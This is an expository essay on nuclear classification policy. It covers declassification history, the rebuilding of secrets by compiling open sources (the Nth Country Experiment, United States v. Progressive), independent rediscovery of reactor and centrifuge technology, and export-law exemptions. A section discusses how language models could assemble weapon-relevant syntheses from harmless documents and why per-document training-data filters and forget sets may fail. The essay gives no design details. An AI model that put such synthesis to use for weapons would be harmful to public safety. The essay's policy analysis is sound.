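For decades, hardly anyone outside the classification system knew what officials had declassified. Scientists told colleagues in their own fields about some decisions, but most reached only classification officers. In 1994 the Department of Energy searched its files and published a compilation of every decision it could find. The seventh edition, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), numbers each decision by year and by its order within that year, so 49-2 is the second decision of 1949. It also lists the exceptions that remained secret at the time.

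The entries show that fields were opened in stages. In 1955 the only open information about the American fusion reactor programme was the government's interest in building a reactor and the locations of the work. By 1959 everything about the programme was open.

The decisions in the compilation release facts rather than documents. A released fact may allow officials to release many documents, or none if every document that contains it also contains other secrets. A count of decisions since 1946 would mean little, because most of them cover several topics and the department warned that its files might contain more decisions that it had not found.

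The share of each field that officials have released is more informative, although it is only an estimate. Quist reports the department's figures from the mid-1990s:

| Field | Share released | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About 50% | 1993 |

The figures fit the Tolman Committee's classes fairly well. Basic science was declassified first, information about civilian power followed when industry wanted it, and about half of the information closest to weapons was still secret after almost fifty years.

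The public record has since become thinner. FAS's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reports that the eighth compilation was the last, and that the department released it only after a freedom-of-information request. The 2018 revision of the regulation also dropped an annual report on declassification, on the grounds that the department had received only one request for it since 1997. FAS's *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* collects individual memoranda from 2003 to 2020. Several of them release the size of the nuclear stockpile for a single year, so officials evidently decided on each year's number separately. The name of the declassified item has been deleted from the title of one 2018 memorandum.

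### The reviews of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the department asked a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review whether it was protecting the right things. In August 1995 the committee recommended strict security around "sharply defined and narrowly circumscribed areas" and less or no classification around everything less sensitive. Anyone who wanted to classify something would have to show that the damage from disclosure clearly outweighed both the public benefit and the cost of secrecy. The committee also wanted the department to prohibit abuses through a formal regulation that courts could review.

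The department was by then conducting its own Fundamental Classification Policy Review. It planned to cover thousands of topics in about 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. Roughly 50 people worked in seven groups, and each group met for only four to six days, mainly to revise drafts from the department's declassification office. The public could also comment. Because the groups had so little time to cover so many topics, the office that wrote the drafts must have greatly influenced the result.

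The final report, dated January 1997, set out 21 principles. One was that every decision must rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security". Another was that secrecy can delay a country's first nuclear weapon but can't prevent it. A third was that being open about fundamental science does not require being open about the technology that applies it. The reviewers also named 137 topics that needed stronger protection, in keeping with the National Research Council's advice to protect less information but protect it better.

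The reviewers also wanted Congress to change the Atomic Energy Act so that information would become Restricted Data only when the Secretary of Energy designated it, and so that officials could reclassify information they had released. They proposed abolishing the category of Formerly Restricted Data too.

The department adopted the advice about individual topics most readily, and released many of them. Its 1998 rules favoured openness in doubtful cases and prohibited several abuses, much as the National Research Council had advised. The larger legal changes did not happen. Restricted Data is still secret by definition, and Formerly Restricted Data still exists. Congress later let officials move information from Formerly Restricted Data back into Restricted Data, but the information stays secret.

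Quist thought that only four of the review's 21 principles resembled policy statements, and that some of the releases that followed had not been adequately studied. The first criticism seems a little harsh, because a principle that requires officials to explain a risk can change decisions even if it names no topic. The second is more serious, because a mistaken release is permanent.

### The rule today

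The statute defines Restricted Data by subject, and the regulation now adds a test of harm. Under the 2018 text, new information becomes Restricted Data only if it falls within the statutory definition and its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. Officials presume the information is secret until the Director of the Office of Classification decides. The Director starts from lists of six kinds of information presumed secret, including detailed weapon designs, and fourteen presumed open, including basic science and civilian power reactors. The Director then weighs seven criteria, which cover harm to security and foreign relations as well as benefits to the public and to government programmes.

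The department must review its nuclear guides at least every five years and declassify whatever no longer meets the standard. Members of the public can propose topics for release. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2026) still had the same definition of a guide in July 2026, with some officials' titles updated.

But the regulation, 10 CFR 1045, may expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May following a presidential order, attached expiry dates to many of the department's regulations. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the department withdrew it after objections. Most of the regulations would expire after one year, but 10 CFR 1045 would last for five because it helps to protect sensitive information. The Secretary can extend it repeatedly, and the department must invite public comment before letting it lapse.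 If it did lapse, the Atomic Energy Act would still make the whole subject secret, but the regulation's harm test, list of open fields and rule for doubtful cases would no longer bind officials.

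## Compilation: rebuilding secrets from open sources

A classification guide covers statements one at a time, so it works poorly when several open statements together reveal something officials want to control. Such a collection of statements is called a compilation.

The Harbour biscuit, the invented ration with a secret wax in its coating, illustrates the problem. Suppose a port publishes cargo records that show where the factory gets its raw materials. A trade magazine reports that the factory has bought ovens that run at an unusually low temperature. A chemistry handbook lists the origins and melting points of plant waxes. A reviewer would approve all three, because none mentions the coating. But a rival who reads them together might narrow the possibilities to a single wax.

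Classification officers distinguish compilation from a simpler problem, association. FAS's *Classification of Associations of Information* explains that an open item can become secret because its link with something else reveals a secret. For example, a drum of wax on a lorry is harmless until somebody labels it "Harbour biscuit". A classification guide can cover this with an entry for the link. Compilations, which FAS covers in a separate chapter, are much harder to list.

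One difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A hundred open facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any technical field contains far more than a hundred facts. Nobody could assess every combination, and a rival could learn which facts to combine from a guide that listed the dangerous ones.

The items also come from different authors, often years apart. If the port and the magazine publish first, the handbook completes the set, although it is the most ordinary of the three. Restricting whichever item comes last would penalise its author for what others had already written, while restricting all three in advance would mean controlling shipping records, catering equipment and basic chemistry.

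A compilation can also help an adversary without revealing any new fact, by saving work. The House Committee on Government Operations describes *United States v. Heine*, a case about a man who sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. Heine took his material from magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers and exhibits at the World's Fair in New York. An appeals court noted in 1945 that anyone willing to "find, sift and collate it" could lawfully have obtained it. The reports were presumably useful to Germany because Heine had done this work. But if saving work is enough to make a compilation secret, a good textbook in a sensitive field would qualify too.

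### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the atomic bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they worried about an unspecified "Nth country" instead. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons in Livermore, California, tested how far open sources could help someone design a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the aim was to find out what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve with only unclassified technology.

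The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, has posted the surviving record. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work soon after finishing physics doctorates at Berkeley and Illinois. Robert Selden, who had a doctorate from Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They worked part-time, and the design took about three person-years.

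The rules required a "credible" weapon with a militarily significant yield, which they did not define. A few such weapons had to be enough to give a small country real influence abroad. The physicists could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a supervisor's raised eyebrow might have told them that they were on the right track. They still needed clearances for weapon design, because their work would produce Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it is created.

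Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966 and staged a "hypothetical test" the following April. Nobody built the device, so the laboratory's experts judged whether it would have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who edited the report on the experiment, told the two men that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. They heard this only after a long series of briefings at the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. The detailed reasons for the experts' judgment are still secret.

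Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, questioned the team's choice of the harder of two known types of bomb. The physicists had chosen it partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and the reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The team said it could have finished the easier type much sooner, so the paper stage probably didn't need to take three years.

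At first the laboratory classified everything about the experiment except that the team had used only open sources and had succeeded. The Department of Energy released a heavily cut version of the main report in 1995, after the Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). Press interviews with Dobson and Selden brought the experiment wider attention in 2003. The department has since released a second report, about the briefings, with even more deletions.

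One of the deletions, the whole bibliography, illustrates compilation in practice. The department withheld the list even though every publication on it was unclassified and anyone may read them.

The experiment is good evidence that an able team could do the design work without secret documents, but it tested only one team, so it is poor evidence about teams in general. Asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory was selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and its report discusses "possible security leak[s]" that the members noticed there and in the open literature. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

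A paper design is also far from a weapon. *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) stresses that the team did not have to produce nuclear material, make the parts or assemble them without getting killed. The physicists assumed a country with the necessary factories. An appendix to their report estimated that plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Frank doubted that anyone could pass on the secret of the bomb in a few pages, since much of a designer's skill comes only with practice.

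### United States v. Progressive

Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without an explosive test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. The main court case on compilation, the government's 1979 suit against *The Progressive*, concerned the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for the magazine, using published material and interviews. The government never claimed that he had seen classified documents.

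On 27 February the Department of Energy received a copy with a request to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, and that the magazine could publish if it cut or rewrote those parts. The editors refused. On 9 March the Justice Department obtained a temporary order against publication.

The government claimed that it could censor even public information if it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". It separately claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. Only the first argument depends on compilation. To support it, the government cited a case about files on the assassination of Martin Luther King, in which a researcher said that deleted names were public because he could work out many of them. The court had answered that information does not automatically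 become public because an expert can piece it together.

The magazine replied that anyone who looked diligently could find the information in the article, and that other countries already had it or could get it. It cited *Heine* to argue that the law should not punish people for passing on public information. It also argued that the country was not at war, that the predicted harm was conjecture, and that the Atomic Energy Act did not specifically prohibit publication. Erwin Knoll, the editor, said the article would show Americans that secrecy did not keep them safe.

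In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He gave weight to the vital concepts that he could not find in public sources, and also to Morland's skill in recognising which information was relevant, asking the right questions and guessing correctly. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which very few people could have done.

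Warren feared the article would help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. He also doubted the information was easy to obtain, because only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test. In the end he relied on a "disparity of risk", because publishing the article by mistake might lead to nuclear war, while a court could correct a mistaken ban.

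The point about five countries is weaker than it looks, because a country without a hydrogen bomb may lack the factories or may not want one. The argument from disparity of risk favours the government whenever officials predict a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Warren's ruling was narrower than his reasoning because he did require evidence that the article was accurate and new. For the same reason, the ruling gives the compilation argument only limited support. The House Committee on Government Operations thought that the way Morland had combined his material decided the case, but Warren could have banned the article for its new concepts alone.

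The magazine soon had better evidence. Two laboratory reports about hydrogen weapons had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of them contained everything the government called the essential secret. In a second opinion in June, Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that the mistaken declassification had not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He also found various press articles too vague to matter because, in his view, mentioning many concepts "that may or may not be important" was very different from specifying the key ones.

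I find this the most persuasive reason for treating some compilations as secret. Open literature contains wrong guesses as well as right ones, and a reader who cannot tell them apart has not learned the secret. By the same reasoning, though, the government did some of the damage itself by confirming Morland's article. The Secretary of Defense stated in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, how the weapon worked. A consultant to the Department of Energy swore that the article went far beyond any other publication. The department normally forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny such articles.

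The case never reached a final ruling. In July the Supreme Court refused to order a faster appeal, on the grounds that the magazine had delayed its own filings. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers a letter that disclosed substantially the same information as Morland's article. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter. The next day another paper, *The Madison Press Connection*, printed it. On 17 September, four days after an appeals court heard arguments about the article, the government asked for both cases to be dismissed because the information was already public. *The Progressive* published the article in November (MTSU, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

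A settlement in September 1980 opened about 95% of the secret court papers. Warren said the government would not prosecute anyone, but the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress a compilation of public facts.

Hansen's letter supports the magazine's claim that other people could work out the secret, but it is imperfect evidence because he wrote it after the government had confirmed that Morland was right. The Department of Energy told Congress in 1980 that the Atomic Energy Act had been an effective legal tool, since judges had granted the orders the department wanted. Representative Paul McCloskey objected that the Act had not suppressed the information. Warren had accepted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb and had hoped the injunction would gain time, and it gained a little less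 than six months.

### The Phillips paper

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had made a similar point in 1976 with a paper on how to design an atomic bomb from public information. He called himself a below-average physics student and wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. His paper is weaker evidence than the Nth Country Experiment, which had rules about sources and had experienced designers judge the result.

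Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. They cite no source, and the claim remains unconfirmed. It also fits the law poorly, because any Restricted Data in the paper would have been secret from the start. An official may have warned Phillips that circulating the paper would break existing law, but that is different from deciding to classify it.

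### Compilation by AI models

To rebuild a secret from open sources, somebody has to find the relevant items, recognise that they matter, reject the wrong ones and work out what the rest imply. Each step used to need a person with time and training. A language model trained on most of the open literature makes the first step much easier, and a capable one can help with the others.

In a trivial sense, every answer from such a model is a compilation, because it draws on many documents at once. Almost all these compilations are harmless, so being a compilation no longer marks a text as unusual. Compilations also become harder to review. Officials could read Morland's article before it appeared because there was only one article and the magazine sent it to them. A model produces a new compilation whenever a user asks for one, and nobody checks it first unless the developer screens the answers.

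Filtering the training data does not solve this. A filter that judges each document separately has the same weakness as a classification guide, because it can pass every document and still leave the model with everything it needs to rebuild the secret. In the studies that Yang reviewed, models rebuilt deleted facts from the ones that remained, which suggests that the concern is realistic. But those studies tested ordinary facts, and a weapon design requires a much longer chain of correct inferences.

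Zhang and Henderson want the government to evaluate two kinds of system for nuclear risk: models with published weights that may contain nuclear information, and AI systems that do research by themselves and might reconstruct secrets with outside tools. They point out that the second kind raises the question of when a synthesis becomes secret, which the *Progressive* case left open. They also expect models to come closer to the legal limit as their ability approaches that of a physics undergraduate like Phillips. That may be the wrong comparison, because the members of the team that persuaded Livermore's designers were unusually good physicists with doctorates.

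Developers' public warnings don't settle the question either. Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 statement in which the AI company Anthropic said it believed models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The statement covers all these fields together and doesn't distinguish between a model that repeats a dangerous document and one that assembles something new from harmless ones.

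No one seems to have published an AI version of the Nth Country Experiment, in which a system would work only from open sources and experienced designers would judge the result. It would be difficult to run. The developer would have to exclude leaked and wrongly declassified documents from the training data, or the system might succeed by copying them. The experiment would also need a comparison group of physicists with an ordinary library, because a small team managed the task in the 1960s without AI. Any detailed result about a weapon design would be Restricted Data, so the public might again learn only that the sources were open and whether the attempt succeeded.

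People could already design a bomb on paper, so an AI system would mainly change how much time and skill the work takes, and how many people could attempt it. They would still need the nuclear material and the factories. For hazards that require less equipment, the work on paper may be a larger share of the difficulty, so the nuclear case would be less reassuring.

The same ability could help officials, who do not always know what is already public. In 1971, when the government tried to stop the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, it showed a judge an intercepted North Vietnamese message as its most serious example of the harm publication would do. According to an account that the House committee quotes, a courier brought the message in a briefcase shackled to his wrist. A reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate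 hearings. A model that had read the open literature could help officials avoid such mistakes, and could warn a reviewer that a harmless-looking paper would reveal a secret when combined with other published work. But the model would probably have to know the secret to give that warning reliably, and officials would then have to guard the model too.

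## Independent rediscovery and the spread of nuclear technology

A rival can also learn a secret by redoing the research. If another company wanted the name of the wax in the Harbour biscuit, a former employee might let it slip at dinner (leakage). The company might pay a baker to copy the recipe (espionage), or work out the name from cargo records and trade magazines (compilation). Or it might test waxes in its own kitchen until one kept the biscuits crisp (independent rediscovery). In the 1970s, academic cryptographers independently rediscovered methods that a British intelligence agency had kept secret.

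A government can respond to leaks and spies by vetting staff, locking up documents and sharing less. Quist records that the Atomic Energy Commission learned on 2 February 1950 that Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was a Soviet spy. The news greatly reduced exchanges of atomic information with Britain. These measures don't prevent rediscovery, because a rival can work out the information without access to the secret. Officials can only restrict the materials, equipment and expert help the rival would need, or release the information once secrecy does more harm than good.

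Few national programmes rediscovered nuclear technology entirely on their own. After Hiroshima, physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and most programmes combined their own research with published papers, foreign training or stolen documents.

### The publication halt of 1940

Nuclear fission was public knowledge before anyone tried to restrict it. German chemists published the discovery in January 1939, and laboratories in several countries repeated it within weeks. Leo Szilard then asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to hold back results on whether fission could sustain a chain reaction. The Paris group published anyway that spring, and the Americans soon did too, since a voluntary halt could work only if every capable laboratory agreed to it.

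The second attempt went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review sensitive papers for American journal editors before printing, and authors generally agreed to wait. By then, however, others were already reaching the important conclusions. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, worked out in March 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible. By the summer, German physicists were studying reactors and their military uses.

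Soviet intelligence analysts and a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, both noticed the gap in American journals. Flyorov had helped to discover a new form of fission in 1940, and early in 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. He found that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. It is hard to say how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already sent home reports on the British project.

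The halt may still have delayed Germany. Fermi measured a property of a material he wanted to use in a reactor and withheld the result. German physicists measured the same property, got a misleading result and chose a scarcer material. Historians disagree about how much this held the German project back, but the episode is probably the best evidence that withholding papers achieved anything. It suggests that withholding a specific result can help even when the general idea is public, if a rival makes a mistake that the published result would have corrected. Official secrecy replaced the voluntary arrangement during the war, and many of the withheld papers appeared in 1946.

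### Reactors and the Geneva conference

After the war the United States tried to keep reactor technology to itself. Quist reports that one of the Commission's three basic principles in 1950 was to exchange no information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until there was international control. Other countries built reactors anyway. Canada had one running in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1946, Britain in 1947 and France in 1948. Norway and the Netherlands started one together in 1951, and a small Soviet power station began supplying electricity in 1954.

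Some of these countries drew on others' work. Canadian and British scientists had worked with the Americans during the war, a physicist who had led the Canadian project later helped the French, and the Soviet Union had spies. The reactor built by Norway and the Netherlands is probably the strongest example of independent rediscovery, because both were small countries without a weapons programme.

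The United States relaxed its rule in 1955. The Commission began to declassify most civilian reactor technology in April, and in August the United Nations held a large conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented work that had recently been secret. When they compared their measurements of basic nuclear properties, the figures largely agreed, so each side had been keeping secret results that the other already had.

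Rediscovery was only one reason for opening the field, which also served the commercial and diplomatic aims behind the 1954 Act. But foreign progress made the decision easier, because continued secrecy would have hampered American firms without denying much to anyone else. In February 1957 the Commission decided it could also release some technology from its military reactor programmes. By the end of 1972, the only programmes with significant secrets left were weapons, naval propulsion and the separation of certain isotopes.

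### Fusion research

Officials declassified research on magnetic confinement fusion more than thirty years before much of the research on inertial confinement fusion. Magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to hold hot fuel in place. The United States and Britain announced in August 1957 that they would jointly declassify research on controlled fusion, and they adopted a common guide the following January. Inertial confinement compresses a tiny pellet of fuel, usually with lasers. Some of the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb, so American officials kept much of the research secret.

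Scientists in Japan and West Germany, who did not work under the American rules, published research in the 1980s on approaches that American laboratories could not discuss openly. The secrecy increasingly applied only to people who already had the information. For example, an American with a clearance might hear a foreign colleague describe a familiar idea at a conference and be unable to say whether it was right.

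The Department of Energy declassified much of the field in the early 1990s. The Secretary of Energy announced some of this on 7 December 1993, in a set of releases that the department called the largest declassification in its history, according to Quist. Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows a boundary failing because outsiders did the work themselves and published it.

### The gas centrifuge

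The list of mostly open subjects in the Department of Energy's compilation includes civilian power reactors but excludes uranium enrichment technologies. Gas centrifuges and other machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb.

The United States led gas centrifuge development at first. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, writes in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) that the country dropped the immature technology midway through the Manhattan Project and later learned from its spies that the Soviet Union had made important progress. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp explains that captured German and Austrian scientists, working with Soviet colleagues, had started from an unsuccessful American design and perfected a better one by 1953.

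These scientists went home in 1956 knowing the principles. In 1957 American intelligence officers interviewed one of them, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers talked at length with one at a conference. The next year the United States hired one to reproduce the Soviet machine. His reports became public between 1958 and 1960. The Commission treated its own centrifuge research as secret, but it ignored its guidelines for his reports because it doubted the Soviet design and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work.

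Officials had already tried to stop sales of the machines. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* describes a 1954 decision in Washington to oppose Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany. By February 1960 a Commission official was warning the State Department that the technology might let as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries make bomb material, according to a summary by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. That year the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to classify centrifuge research.

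Kemp thinks this came too late. Israel and France began programmes in about 1960, China in 1961, Australia in 1965, and Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil in the 1970s. Almost all of them started from the released American reports. The centrifuge is therefore weaker evidence about rediscovery than it first appears. The American government wanted to keep the idea secret but had already published it, so other countries only had to redo the engineering.

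The allies then relaxed the rule for commercial reasons. The three European governments had formed an enrichment consortium, and in 1974 they moved part of the technology into a less strictly protected category. The United States did something similar in 1978 to lower the cost of building a plant in Ohio. Quist notes that the American label for this information survived until 2000, fifteen years after the plant was cancelled. A 1967 review had kept centrifuges secret, along with any other separation method that showed practical promise. The wording covered methods nobody had yet invented, and decades later the US government classified information about one of them, SILEX.

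For much of the Cold War, American officials did not know how far centrifuge technology had spread. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but Kemp writes that American intelligence routinely judged that it had none and learned otherwise only after the Soviet collapse, 34 years later. Officials needed to know who already had the technology to decide whether it was still worth keeping secret.

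### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) uses the history of centrifuges to ask whether governments can still limit nuclear weapons by controlling technology. It compares programmes in twenty countries and draws on once-secret American and British government studies. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, counts 21 programmes and reports that the researchers interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

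Kemp coded each country partly by whether it had foreign help. In his chapter for Sokolski, he counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 of which developed the machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons material. He also argues that people exaggerate the importance of the black market. China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil all had programmes before they received outside help, and he thinks those programmes had either succeeded already or almost certainly would have.

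He concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him explaining that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' own capabilities have grown. Export controls and secrecy can't reverse that growth, so he wants governments to focus on reducing states' motives for seeking weapons, including the threats they face and the prestige they expect to gain.

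The 70% figure describes countries that ended up with centrifuges, so it doesn't give the chance that a country which tries will succeed. It also counts countries that began with the American reports as having worked "without foreign assistance". The claim about the six countries with earlier programmes is partly a judgement about what would have happened without help, which can't be settled from archives. Even if the true share is well below 70%, several countries succeeded by themselves, and controls alone would not have stopped them.

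Other specialists give suppliers a much larger role. Carnegie (2010), summarising an event it held with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on the nuclear trade, wrote that countries and groups seeking weapons "rarely generate programs on their own" and get help from states, firms and smuggling networks. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Stockholm arms-control institute SIPRI, says that foreign technology obtained for peaceful purposes played a prominent part in known cases of proliferation. It treats all those cases as failures of export control, which implies that better controls might have worked. Inspectors in Iraq in 1991 and 1992 found large purchases from Western firms, and the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* reports that supplier countries responded in 1992 with new guidelines for dual-use goods.

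The best reply to Kemp is that controls can be worthwhile even if they only cause delay. An early study by a contractor for the Commission, published by the National Security Archive, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. Kemp accepts that efforts to block purchases delayed Pakistan and Iran, though they did not make either give up. He also told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled because of their own institutions, and that technological barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Libya renounced its programme in 2003 without having built a bomb, so the delay mattered a great deal in that case.

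Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that every dedicated nuclear weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, while only three of the ten launched later did. If technical difficulty were decisive, the later projects should have done better, because the technology had become easier. Stricter controls may explain some of the failures, since most international controls date from around 1970 or later. Poor management and political pressure may explain others, but ten cases are too few to separate these causes.

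This dispute is mostly about equipment and expert help. Evidence that blocking a shipment delayed Iran is only weak evidence that keeping a report secret would have done the same. Justifying secrecy requires evidence that the knowledge itself was scarce, and basic knowledge of centrifuges was no longer scarce by the 1970s.

### Knowledge that documents do not contain

A 1995 paper by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, then at the University of Edinburgh, seems to point the other way. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that designing a weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and that documents don't fully convey. They interviewed American weapon designers, who stressed the judgement that newcomers developed over years of work with experienced colleagues. If design and testing stopped for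 long enough, the experienced designers would retire without successors. Later designers would have the files but would have to relearn much of the skill, and in that limited sense the weapons could be "uninvented".

The Soviet bomb supports part of this. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information from Los Alamos, yet Soviet scientists did not test their first bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans. Shortages of uranium and factories caused some of that delay, so a lack of tacit knowledge cannot explain all of it. The Nth Country Experiment is a partial counterexample, because its physicists produced a design without any experience of weapon design, but only on paper.

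Kemp's history supports MacKenzie and Spinardi more than one might expect. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole design information for his country's programme. Kemp argues in Sokolski that the documents were incomplete and that the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. By contrast, he thinks help from experienced German engineers did speed up the work in South Africa and Iraq. In 1957, too, the technology travelled mainly with the scientists who had built it.

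But the independent programmes also show that a new group can acquire tacit knowledge on its own, so the need for it slows rediscovery without preventing it. A country without experienced people must spend time on trial and error, and keeping documents secret prolongs this only if the documents would have prevented some of the errors.

Both arguments imply that written secrets are less important. On Kemp's view, locking up a secret document gains little because many countries can recreate its contents. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies that a thief would get less from the document than its owner fears, because the thief would lack the skill to use it. Their view leaves governments more to gain than Kemp's does from controlling who trains and advises whom.

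A developer can easily collect papers and manuals for a forget set, but it is harder to cover the help an experienced colleague gives, which is mostly explaining why an attempt failed and what to change next. Some of that advice exists in writing, and a language model may be able to supply more of it in conversation. A forget set made only of formal documents would probably leave much of the model's ability to give such advice in place.

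## Public domain and fundamental research: exemption by publication

American export law exempts most public information, whatever its subject, because keeping a document from foreigners achieves little if they can buy it in a bookshop. Officials applying this rule consider who can get the information and on what terms, and need not judge what a reader could do with it. A companion rule covers research that scientists intend to publish, so much of university science is exempt before anyone has written it up.

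The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the information and software that fall outside the EAR, the regulations for civil and dual-use items. The list includes published information, the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses, and open patents. Technology counts as published only if it is unclassified and somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Sending a manuscript to a journal editor, reviewer or co-author in any country also counts, if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. Dutch officials took a stricter view under European rules when they required an export licence for an influenza paper.

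The EAR define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Whatever comes out of such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. A professor can therefore discuss an unfinished result with a foreign student, a conversation that might otherwise count as an export.

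The ITAR, the regulations for military items, exempt information in the public domain, but on narrower terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* section lists fundamental research as one way information can enter the public domain.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on a public website | Enough by itself | Public release counts after the responsible government agency has approved it |
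| Open conferences | In any country | In the United States |
| Manuscripts sent to editors and co-authors | Exempt if the author means to publish | The definition has no such provision |
| Who can do fundamental research | The definition sets no limit | Accredited universities in the United States |
| Review before publication | Some kinds are allowed | The exemption ends if the university accepts restrictions on publication |

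The approval requirement brings back some judgement of content. An engineer who puts missile drawings online without permission may not have placed them in the public domain, because an official should have reviewed them first. But the ITAR definition also lists sales in bookshops and copies in public libraries, without mentioning approval. Requiring less scrutiny for a drawing in a paperback than for the same drawing on a website seems hard to justify.

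### What ends the exemption

A contract clause can decide whether a scientific result is controlled, without changing how useful the result would be to a rival. Suppose the wax in the Harbour biscuit counted as controlled technology under the EAR, and a university laboratory identified it in an experiment funded by the factory. If the laboratory is free to publish, the name of the wax is exempt and a foreign student can work on the project. If the contract lets the factory forbid publication, the name is controlled, and telling the student may require a licence. The name stays exempt if the factory only checks that the paper does not reveal a baking temperature it supplied in confidence, or briefly delays publication to protect patent rights. If the contract bans publication for two years, the name becomes exempt when the ban ends.

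Government sponsors can also attach conditions, such as requiring their permission to publish or barring foreigners from taking part. Under the EAR, the results then qualify for the exemption only if the researchers have satisfied those conditions and are free to publish. A general reminder that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, does not end the exemption. The ITAR are stricter, because federally funded university research does not count as fundamental if specific controls on access and dissemination apply to its results.

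The exemption also covers only the results of the research. If a manufacturer lends a laboratory controlled drawings, the drawings stay controlled even when the laboratory publishes everything it learns from them.

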